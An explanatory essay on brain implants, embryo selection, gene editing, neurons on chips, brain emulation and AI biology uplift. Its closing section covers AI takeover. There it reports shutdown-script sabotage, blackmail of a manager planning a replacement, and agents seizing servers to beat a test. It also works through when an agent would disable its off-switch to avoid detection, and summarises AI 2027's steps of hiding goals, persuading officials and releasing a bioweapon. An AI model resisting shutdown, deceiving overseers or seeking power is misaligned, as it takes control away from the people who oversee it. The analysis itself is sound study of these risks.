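Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons change how often they fire in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Different neurons respond to different movements, and electrodes next to them can pick up the spikes. This works even in many people who are paralysed, because the injury or disease has disconnected the muscles from the brain but left the motor cortex able to form the command.

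A program called a decoder turns spikes into cursor movements, but it must first be trained on examples. The user watches a target on a screen and tries to move towards it while the computer records which neurons fire. The decoder learns how the firing relates to the intended movement, then uses this to predict the direction and speed the user wants. The user can click by trying to squeeze a hand. Robot arms are controlled in the same way, but there are more movements to decode. One Neuralink participant fed himself with such an arm, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

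The signals drift, partly because the electrodes shift slightly, so a decoder gradually becomes less accurate. Neuralink's participants used to spend about ten minutes a day recalibrating it. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that the company trained new decoders on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which cut this to about ten minutes a week for some users.

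Decoding speech takes an extra step, which is turning the sounds a user tries to make into words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Few people could understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speaking. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic voice modelled on his old one can read them out.

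He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. With his earlier methods, he communicated at six or seven words a minute. When he copied sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Accuracy was lower at home, where he rated 53% of sentences as completely right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99.2% accuracy about 92% of them would be perfect if errors were independent. Part of the gap comes from older decoders, which he used for most of the study, but conversation is also harder to decode than prepared sentences.

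Card's team had first reported on the same man in 2024, with a word accuracy of about 97%. In 2025, Maitreyee Wairagkar and other members of the team turned his brain signals into sound without first converting them to text. The voice was almost immediate and he could change its intonation, but listeners understood only a little over half the words.

### Sending signals into the brain

Reading from the brain is much further along than writing to it. Current from an electrode activates many nearby neurons at once, whereas seeing a face or feeling a texture involves a detailed pattern of activity across a great many neurons. Crude stimulation can still be useful when it doesn't have to convey detailed information. For example, deep brain stimulation eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by changing the activity of a whole brain region.

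In 2002, Kevin Warwick, who was healthy, tested an implant that carried signals both to and from his nervous system. Surgeons put the electrodes into a nerve in his forearm, not his brain. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, Warwick describes receiving signals from an ultrasonic sensor, which gave him a rough sense of nearby objects. He also drove a wheelchair with his nerve signals and felt pulses from the fingertips of a distant robot hand when it gripped something. His wife had a similar implant, and when she moved her hand three times, he received three pulses, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who followed his work, met engineers who did not consider it real science.

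The experiments showed that a healthy person could learn to use a new kind of signal. But a vibrating wristband connected to the same ultrasonic sensor could have provided much the same information without surgery. Three pulses also convey far less information than a phone call.

Neuralink hopes to restore sight with an implant called Blindsight, which would convert camera images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex. No person has received one, and the company has published results only from monkeys, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes one stroke patient whose implant both stimulates the brain as therapy and reads its signals so that the patient can control a computer, which its maker, CorTec, believes is a first.

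Characters in science fiction often upload skills to their brains. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why this would be difficult even with perfect electrodes. A pianist's skill depends on the size of their hands, the strength of their fingers and how their brain has learned to correct mistakes. If surgeons could copy the pianist's pattern of brain activity into someone else's brain, it would not match that person's hands. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

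### How fast the best users are

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of targets, one of which lights up at a time. The achieved bitrate is

bitrate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time

where N is the number of targets. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so log₂ gives roughly how many such questions it would take to single out one target. The formula treats one target as a delete key, which is why it uses N − 1. It subtracts mistakes because each one would take another selection to erase.

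Neuralink's test, called Webgrid, can have 30 rows of 30 squares, or 900 targets. Suppose someone makes 66 correct and 6 incorrect selections in a minute. Since log₂(899) is about 9.8, the bitrate is

9.8 × (66 − 6) / 60 = 9.8 bits per second

In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second by one of its participants. Its previous record was 10.39.

| Task | With an implant | Healthy people |
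|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor | up to 11.3 bits per second | 8 to 10 bits per second on average with a mouse |
| Typing | up to 40 words a minute | about 23 words a minute on a phone |
| Speaking | 56 words a minute on average at home; 78 in a 2023 laboratory study | 90 to 170 words a minute |

The mouse and implant typing figures come from Neuralink, as reported by Tesla Mag. Participants typed by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with each movement standing for a letter. The figures for phone typing (115 characters a minute) and ordinary speech come from *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of earlier implants. People usually type much faster on a full-size keyboard than on a phone, and many would beat 40 words a minute. Card and colleagues' participant averaged the 56 words a minute in everyday use.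 Sean Metzger and colleagues reported the 78 words a minute in 2023 using a different implant, with about a quarter of the words wrong.

Neuralink says its cursor record is better than most able-bodied people can do, a claim that nobody has independently checked, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The claim may well be true, but it compares the company's best and well-practised participant with ordinary mouse users. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the best score at Neuralink as 17.1 bits per second, which is so far above the record for implants that someone must have set it by hand.

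Bitrates from different tests are also hard to compare. On a 14 × 14 grid, Card and colleagues' participant scored 2.9 bits per second with his implant and only 0.8 with an eye tracker, a camera that follows his gaze. On a 6 × 6 grid with larger targets, he scored 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker. The eye tracker, which needs no surgery, may be the better device for someone who wants to press large buttons.

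A high bitrate doesn't necessarily mean fast writing. On a grid of 900 squares, 11.32 bits per second is about 69 correct selections a minute, which would be about 14 words a minute if each selection were a letter. Larger keys and autocomplete would help, but the speech implant would still be much faster for conversation.

### How many people have implants

| Developer | Electrodes | People | Status in late 2026 |
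|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink (US) | 1,024, on threads in the brain | More than 30 | US regulator has approved a pivotal trial |
| Synchron (US) | On a mesh tube inside a blood vessel | 10 with the first version | Recruitment for second version paused |
| Paradromics (US) | Dense array in the brain | 1 long-term | Early feasibility study |
| Precision Neuroscience (US) | 1,024, on a film on the brain's surface | Dozens, temporarily | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |
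| Neuracle (China) | 8, outside the brain's protective membrane | 36 | On sale in China |
| NeuroXess (China) | Flexible, under the membrane | Dozens of exploratory cases | Fast-track review |

The table lists about 77 long-term implants, not counting NeuroXess. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, covers another 29 cases in academic studies, all with Blackrock Neurotech electrodes. Probably between 100 and 200 people worldwide have therefore had a long-term implant to read movement or speech.

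China's regulator authorised Neuracle's NEO on 13 March 2026, making it the first such implant approved for general sale, according to El Cronista's *China BEATS ELON MUSK and approves the NEO brain implant*. It is also one of the simplest, with eight sensors that detect when someone with a spinal injury is trying to grasp and an air-powered glove that closes the hand. All 36 patients improved to some degree, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. One man could write his name again after nearly a year of rehabilitation, Arora (2026) reports in *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink*. NeuroXess's device, also meant to restore hand movement, entered China's fast-track review in July, according to Qi (2026) in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*.

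American companies are still running trials. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that on 25 November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the large study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Two weeks earlier, Synchron had stopped recruiting because of problems with the wire that connects its electrodes to the electronics. The company said it had found no danger to patients. In June it was still planning a pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Paradromics implanted its device in its first long-term participant in 2026 and plans to follow her for six years.

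At that pace, enhancement of healthy people is a long way off even if the devices are good enough. Developers first have to show that implants are safe for patients who have much more to gain. Musk had forecast about a thousand Neuralink patients by 2026.

### Electrodes, surgery and scarring

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown at a similar rate. Warwick's array had 100 electrodes in 2002, and the first Neuralink patient received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling every six and a half years. If that number kept doubling every seven years, an implant with a million electrodes would arrive around the 2090s.

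Later methods have exceeded that trend in mice, where microscopes can film the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. The neurons have to carry a gene that makes them glow when they fire, and light does not travel far through brain tissue, so researchers can't simply use these methods in people.

Surgeons have to open the skull to place electrodes in the brain, which risks bleeding and infection. Scar tissue can then form around the electrodes and weaken the signal. Implants that stay outside the brain avoid much of this damage but pick up less detail, because they record the combined activity of many neurons. Heat also limits implants, because the electronics warm the surrounding tissue and only a small rise in temperature is safe. An implant with ten times as many channels therefore has to use much less power for each one.

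Some electrodes also stop working. Only 10 to 15% worked in the first Neuralink patient after threads pulled out of his brain, and 39% worked in the second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after it made changes. Card and colleagues used an older type of electrode, and more than 90% still detected spikes after 19 months. However, the wires pass through the man's skin, and a care partner has to connect them every day.

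With only about 100 to 150 working electrodes, roughly as many as Warwick had, the first Neuralink patient controlled a cursor at what Musk called twice the world record speed. Better decoding made up for many of the lost electrodes. More electrodes should still help with harder tasks such as speech, but a user's speed will not necessarily increase in proportion to their number.

### The 10-bits-per-second argument

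The brain's own speed may limit what an implant can do for its user. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which Jiang summarises, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed activities including typing, memory and perception, and found that in all of them people make the decisions that determine the outcome at roughly 10 bits per second.

Someone who types 120 words a minute, for example, produces about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit of information, because a reader can guess many of the letters from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder adds no information, since the text stays the same. By this measure, the 56 words a minute from Card and colleagues' speech implant come to about 5 bits per second.

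If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy person would gain little from a faster connection, because hands and mouths already keep up with how fast people decide what to do. They remark, half in jest, that an implant with a huge number of channels might eventually let someone communicate about as fast as they could by phone.

Studies of typists and speakers could miss a faster stream of thought, because people have always had to express themselves through their bodies. Jiang accepts that the speed of thought is an open question but doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than speech or typing, since the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. Neuralink's results so far fit a limit near 10 bits per second. Without using their hands, its best participants score about 10 or 11 bits per second, close to mouse users. This is only weak evidence, because they still have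 to find each target with their eyes. Neuralink is also testing a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target. If that produced 30 or 40 bits per second, the argument for the limit would be much weaker.

The company Paradromics replies that coordinating the joints of a body takes 465 bits per second, which is a good reason to build better implants for people with robot arms. But most of that information comes from practised movements and reflexes. Someone who picks up a cup, for example, does not consciously choose the angle of every finger. Sending the information faster would make the arm move more gracefully, but it would not give the user more ideas.

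Paradromics also claims in *Think Fast* that its implant can transfer more than 200 bits per second. That figure measures how much information the device can carry, which Jiang distinguishes from how much a person can deliberately express. An implant might detect that someone is tired, is paying attention to a sound, or is considering three different words. The computer could use all of that to make better predictions, but the person still has to decide which word they mean, or the computer would be speaking for them.

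A better case for enhancement relies on an AI system predicting what its user wants, but this would work just as well with typed or spoken instructions as with an implant. A few words can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's background knowledge, so an AI system that knew its user well might turn a short instruction into days of work. Ten bits per second would then be enough to direct a company.

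### Claims about enhancement

No implant has yet made a healthy person better at thinking. Warwick gained a new sense and remote control of some machines, and the participants in the current trials have regained abilities that most people have. Researchers have reported modest memory gains from stimulating the brains of epilepsy patients, but those patients already had electrodes for medical reasons, and many started with poor memories.

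Musk sees medical use as a first step towards a device that gives able-bodied people superpowers, Fortune reports, and Neuralink has described its aim as symbiosis with AI. The company plans to explore voluntary enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to Contrary Research. In 2024 Musk said implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*).

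The record has grown far more slowly than that. The best participant in a 2017 study reached 3.7 bits per second, and the record reached 11.32 in 2026, so it has doubled about every six years. At that rate, implants would reach 100 bits per second in the mid-2040s and a million in the 2120s. This trend is very rough because it rests on two results from different tests. Faster decoding could beat it, while a limit in the brain would end it much sooner. To meet Musk's date, the record would have to double about every two months until 2029.

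An implant that speeds up communication would not necessarily improve the quality of what people communicate. Warwick confused the two when he argued that, because communication is such an important part of intelligence, anyone with an implant would become considerably more intelligent and people without one would fall behind. Someone with a faster internet connection can look up more facts, but they don't automatically draw better conclusions from them. An implant that improved memory or reasoning could make someone more intelligent, but it would require much better ways of writing to the brain than anyone has demonstrated.

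Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tested a prototype that lets one participant in its speech trial give instructions to the AI agent Grok through his implant. This is the nearest thing to the enhanced elite imagined in the first section. Neuralink hasn't published how fast or reliable the connection is. It could be very useful to someone who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person could probably give the same instruction faster aloud.

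## Biotechnology as a route to enhanced people or living machines

Electronic implants are only one way some people might become much more capable than everyone else. Parents could choose or edit their children's genes, and a computer might one day run a copy of a person's brain. Takeover stories also feature machines built from living cells and microscopic machines that multiply like bacteria.

| Route | Best demonstration so far | Next missing step | Slowest delay |
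|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Companies sell genetic scores for embryos | A much better predictor of intelligence | Over 20 years for a child to grow up |
| Gene editing | A treatment designed for one baby's mutation | Safe changes to many genes in an embryo | The same |
| Living machines | Neurons on a chip that improve at Pong | Skills that build up from day to day | Weeks or months to grow the cells |
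| Brain emulation | A wiring map of a whole fly brain | A faithful emulation of any small animal | Scanning a human brain, about ten years with 30,000 microscopes |
| Microscopic replicators | Bacteria with a pared-down genome | A working design that doesn't start from a living cell | Laboratory research of unknown length |

### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each one, and software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or the risk of a disease. Parents then choose the embryo with the best score.

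The average gain in IQ from choosing the best embryo, compared with picking one at random, is roughly

gain = 15 × m × √(r² / 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. r² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the polygenic score can predict. The formula halves it because siblings differ from each other genetically less than strangers do. m is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

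| Share of IQ differences the score predicts | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the scores then available would give a gain of about 2.5 points, which matches the smallest figure in the table. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* is more optimistic and gives an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming a score that captures all the variance in intelligence that common genetic variants could explain, which is at least 33%. Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60%. A better predictor helps more, but r² has to quadruple to double the gain.

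Parents in some countries can already buy polygenic screening of embryos, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, and one company ranks embryos by predicted cognitive ability and household income. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that the technique isn't ready for clinics. *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the evidence comes from models, not from children born after selection. Even for disease, the main selling point, the modeled reduction in risk from choosing the best-scoring of ten embryos over a random one was usually very small and highly uncertain, according to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*.

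A gain of a few points in a group's average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a group's average rose by 11.5 points and its spread stayed the same, about 1 in 80 would score above 145, and with a 3.3-point rise, about 1 in 370 would. Widespread selection with a very good predictor could therefore produce many more exceptionally clever people. They would still need money, allies and luck to gain power, and they would compete with clever people whose parents did not use selection.

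People enhanced through embryo selection would also have to grow up first. A child whose parents chose the embryo in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected the effects over the following 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)", with larger ones possible over several generations. Five generations would take about 125 years. Biologists might shorten this by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, which would let them run several rounds of selection in the laboratory. Mice have been born from eggs grown this way, but no human has. A baby born after the last round would still take 20 years to become an adult.

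Self-sufficient AI would probably arrive while the first of these children were still at primary school if Cotra's forecast is right, but they would be in their late forties if Lee's is. A genetically enhanced elite could therefore plausibly compete for power only if AI develops about as slowly as Lee expects.

### Editing genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so in principle it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing therapy that researchers had designed for his particular mutation in about six months. The therapy corrected only a single fault in his liver cells, and his children will not inherit the change.

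Intelligence is a much harder target because thousands of variants affect it, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers also often don't know which variants cause the differences. Polygenic scores rely on correlations, as *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* notes, and a variant may predict a trait only because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby variant that affects the trait. This matters less for embryo selection, since the chosen embryo has the whole stretch of DNA, but editing only the predictive variant would not change the trait.

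In the best-known attempt to edit embryos that became children, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV. He announced their birth in 2018 and later went to prison. In 2025, several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable edits, while at least two American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing to prevent disease. Even if one of them succeeded quickly, nobody could test whether its edits made adults more intelligent until the children grew up.

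### Insects, muscle and neurons on chips

Living tissue has some advantages as a machine part. Muscle is soft and efficient, and an insect can scramble over rubble that would stop most small robots. Engineers in Singapore steer cockroaches with electrical pulses from a small backpack, and in 2025 they sent ten to help search for survivors after an earthquake in Myanmar. In 2022, researchers at Harvard and Emory universities built a small artificial fish driven by human heart muscle cells, which swam for more than three months in a nutrient solution. These machines are too weak to do a factory robot's work, and the fish can't operate outside its tank.

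Neurons might be more useful as a kind of computer. In the best-known test, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected living neurons to the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They grew the neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight of the electrodes signalled the ball's position through the location and frequency of their pulses. The computer moved the paddle up if one region of the culture was more active, and down if another was.

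Hitting the ball does not in itself reward neurons in a dish, so the researchers had to add a reward. They based it on a theory that nervous systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. The cells received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed. If the theory was right, the cells would change their activity in ways that avoided the random pulses.

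In 399 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared rally length, the number of hits before a miss, in the first 5 minutes and the following 15. Only the living cultures that could sense the ball improved. Chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle that moved at random did not. In a second set of 486 sessions, the researchers replaced the pulses after each hit or miss with silence, or let the ball bounce on after a miss. The cells improved only when they received the original feedback.

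The controls are strong evidence that feedback changed how the cells behaved, but the effect was modest. Human cells started out worse than chips with no cells, and by the end they still had no significant advantage over those chips in rallies of more than three hits. Performance did not improve significantly from one day to the next over three days of testing, and it stayed below that of a computer program, which can play Pong perfectly.

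The word "sentience" in the title of Kagan and colleagues' paper drew more criticism than the data. They defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, far less than most readers would take the word to mean. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), signed by thirty scientists, describes a "widespread negative reaction" among researchers. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, that the experiment was "super cool" but that the cells showed simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence.

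Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the Pong experiment, has since moved on to the shooting game Doom. In a company video from February 2026, about 200,000 human neurons steered a character along corridors and fired at enemies. The character was clumsy and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. The newer system plays a more complicated game with fewer neurons than the Pong cultures, which had about 800,000 cells (Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*). However, the video is weaker evidence than the Pong paper, and it doesn't show how much the ordinary software around the cells contributed to the playing.

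Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence built from living neurons might arrive before the silicon kind, but events since then have made that look unlikely. Software can also be copied in seconds, while one type of human cell culture in the Pong study took 73 days to develop synchronised activity. All the cells need a constant supply of nutrients, so a takeover by machines that ran on neurons would need laboratories to keep the cells alive.

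### Copying a human brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would give a computer the abilities of a particular person. If it worked, the owner of enough computers could run thousands of copies of the best engineer or general, possibly much faster than the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce similar behaviour. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain, so it would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

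To make one, researchers would have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map their connections after death, and combine the two in a computer model. Mapping has advanced the furthest. A machine cuts the preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, electron microscopes photograph them, and software traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a roundworm's nervous system, in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. The last column below applies the zebrafish price to larger brains.

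| Tissue | Neurons | Progress | Cost at $100 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly brain | about 140,000 | Complete map | $14 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 120,000 | Traced by software, with a small part checked by people | $12 million |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | Projects cover 2–3% at most | $7 billion |
| Whole human brain | about 86 billion | Less than a millionth imaged at this detail | $8.6 trillion |

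These costs are probably too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more tangled. A fly's 140,000 neurons occupy about 0.04 cubic millimetres, a small fraction of the space that a similar number takes up in a mouse. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full mouse programme to cost $100 million to $1 billion, which assumes that prices will fall far below $100 a neuron. At the price per neuron implied by that mouse estimate, a human brain would cost about $120 billion to $1.2 trillion.

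From 1986 to 2025, the cost of mapping a neuron halved about every five years. If that continued, mapping a human brain would cost $100 billion in about 2060 and $1 billion in the 2090s. Better AI could speed this up considerably, because checking the software's work has been the most expensive part. Reviewers of the largest human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 150 million people working full-time for a year, but recent methods need far less correction. AI would speed up the microscopes less, and scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 of them.

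A complete map of a brain would not be enough to emulate it. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's 302 neurons for 40 years, but models of the worm still reproduce only some basic behaviours. A map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how chemicals such as hormones change its activity. Researchers need recordings from living brains to find that out, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings will never be possible in humans.

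One proposal is to learn how structure determines behaviour in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can measure both, and then use those rules to fill in what they can't measure in larger brains. This is sensible, but nobody knows whether the rules will carry over. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. One team has run a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the connections from brain scans, so the model had as many neurons as a human brain but wasn't a copy of any particular person's.

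Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding might speed up progress considerably. An AI that could solve the field's problems quickly would itself be a much more immediate source of power than the emulations it helped to make.

### Microscopic machines that copy themselves

Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI includes a route that avoids robot factories. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagined that an advanced AI civilisation might eventually run on microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Superintelligent AI in a data centre might develop these machines by directing people and robots through years of laboratory work. She thinks the machines could be "semi-biological" rather than fully artificial.

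Bacteria prove that microscopic self-copying machines can exist, but nobody knows yet whether people could design new ones that do useful work, such as building chips. The closest humans have come is to simplify existing life. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow on its own in a laboratory. They did not know what 149 of those genes did, and they had to put the genome into an existing cell to make it work.

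Much of the delay with ordinary robots would come from building enough of them, but microscopic machines could copy themselves. If they doubled every hour and had enough food and energy, one would become a billion in about 30 hours. Almost all the delay would be in inventing the first one, and forecasters have no trend to extend because nobody has built a series of gradually better prototypes.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much a very intelligent AI could shorten that research. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this route. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably work something out, but thinks it might require a completely different kind of technology and take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways but have no idea how to build an actual bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land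 on a branch.

Neither of them can settle the matter with current evidence. An AI might progress quickly if it could test most designs in simulation, but slowly if it had to wait for real experiments, as in a chip plant. Cotra's uncertainty about the date is reasonable, but being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen within ten years. A forecast that depends heavily on this route is mostly a judgement about superintelligence.

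### AI assistance in biology

An engineered disease would require neither robots nor cyborgs, although deaths alone would not put anyone in control. The risk AI adds depends on how much it helps people who could not otherwise make such a disease. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models help novices with biology tasks. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to make a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

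Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a sizeable benefit, but probably not a tenfold improvement. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

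Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over time, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often made mistakes on one of the more technical tasks.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter biological safeguards for new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a weapon, though neither company said it had shown that they would. The trial doesn't prove this caution wrong, because companies have to decide on safeguards before such a study is finished, and even a 1.4-fold increase could matter if many people tried. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much newer models would help, or how much AI could help a trained biologist.

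## Whether capable machines could take control from people

A machine that can hack a company or run a factory does not control the world if people can still stop it. Most of the disagreement about takeover is over whether such abilities would lead to control. That depends on what goals the machines would have and how people would respond, and engineering tests provide little evidence about either.

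### Why a machine might seek power

Bostrom illustrates his argument that power is useful for almost any goal with an AI system built only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more paperclips with more money, electricity and factories, and it would make none if someone switched it off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro makes a similar point about a system built only to win at chess, which would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might turn it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

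Suppose an AI agent cares only about finishing its task and expects a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. It could disable the switch, but people might notice and stop it. If the chance of being caught is 2%, disabling the switch raises the agent's chance of finishing from 90% to 98%. If the chance of being caught is 30%, disabling the switch lowers its chance of finishing to 70%, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The same agent could therefore behave well while it was weak and misbehave once it could avoid detection.

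Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says there is no reason to build machines with a drive for self-preservation, and that AI would have no desire to take control. This doesn't answer the argument, because the paperclip maker has no such drive either. A better objection is that power can be useful for a goal without being worth the effort of getting it. An assistant that controlled an airline could book flights more reliably, but taking over the airline would take far longer than booking a flight. The argument that machines would seek power is much stronger for open-ended goals, such as maximising a company's profits, and for systems that work on them for months.

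Developers can also train a system to give weight to how it reaches its goal. If the agent in the example gave enough weight to leaving the switch alone, it would do so even when nobody was watching. Such an agent is hard to tell apart from one that has only learned not to get caught, since both would behave the same way in training.

Pinker replies that engineers have a culture of safety and would not release a dangerous system by accident. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens this argument, because OpenAI's engineers did not intend their agents to attack another company. It doesn't refute the argument, since the damage was limited and people stopped the agents.

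### What tests and incidents show

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over servers to beat a test, which is the pattern the power-seeking argument predicts. In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some OpenAI models kept working on maths problems by rewriting a script that was about to shut them down. They occasionally did so even after researchers told them to allow the shutdown. In Anthropic's tests the same year, set in a simulated company, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a manager who planned to replace them.

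None of these cases shows a system with a lasting plan to gain power. The researchers designed the blackmail test to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal, and Anthropic had not seen the same behaviour in real use. A model that disables a shutdown script may only have learned that finishing problems earns a reward. That would still be a safety problem, but a much narrower one than a general desire to survive.

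According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. To cause one, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out five months before the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents gained access to real systems but held it only for days.

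### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has the most detailed published account of a takeover that involves robots. The takeover happens in one of its two endings, in which the United States and China keep racing each other. The team rewrote the story many times until they found it plausible, and they admit that "much of this is guesswork".

| Step | What the AI does | What the scenario assumes about people |
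|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Hides its real goals | Leaders keep using it because they fear falling behind China |
| Politics | Uses superhuman persuasion to make its adoption go smoothly | Most officials welcome its help, and its critics lose credibility |
| Robot build-up | Directs a rapid expansion of industry | The government wants the robots, and workers help to build them |
| Removal of humans | Releases a biological weapon once it has enough robots | Nobody discovers the plan in time or mounts an effective defence |

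In 80,000 Hours' *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo imagines people doing most of the early work voluntarily. AI companies would buy car factories and pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. Superintelligent AI would direct the workers through their phones, much as it does in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Kokotajlo expects this to go about five times as fast as American industrial mobilisation in the Second World War.

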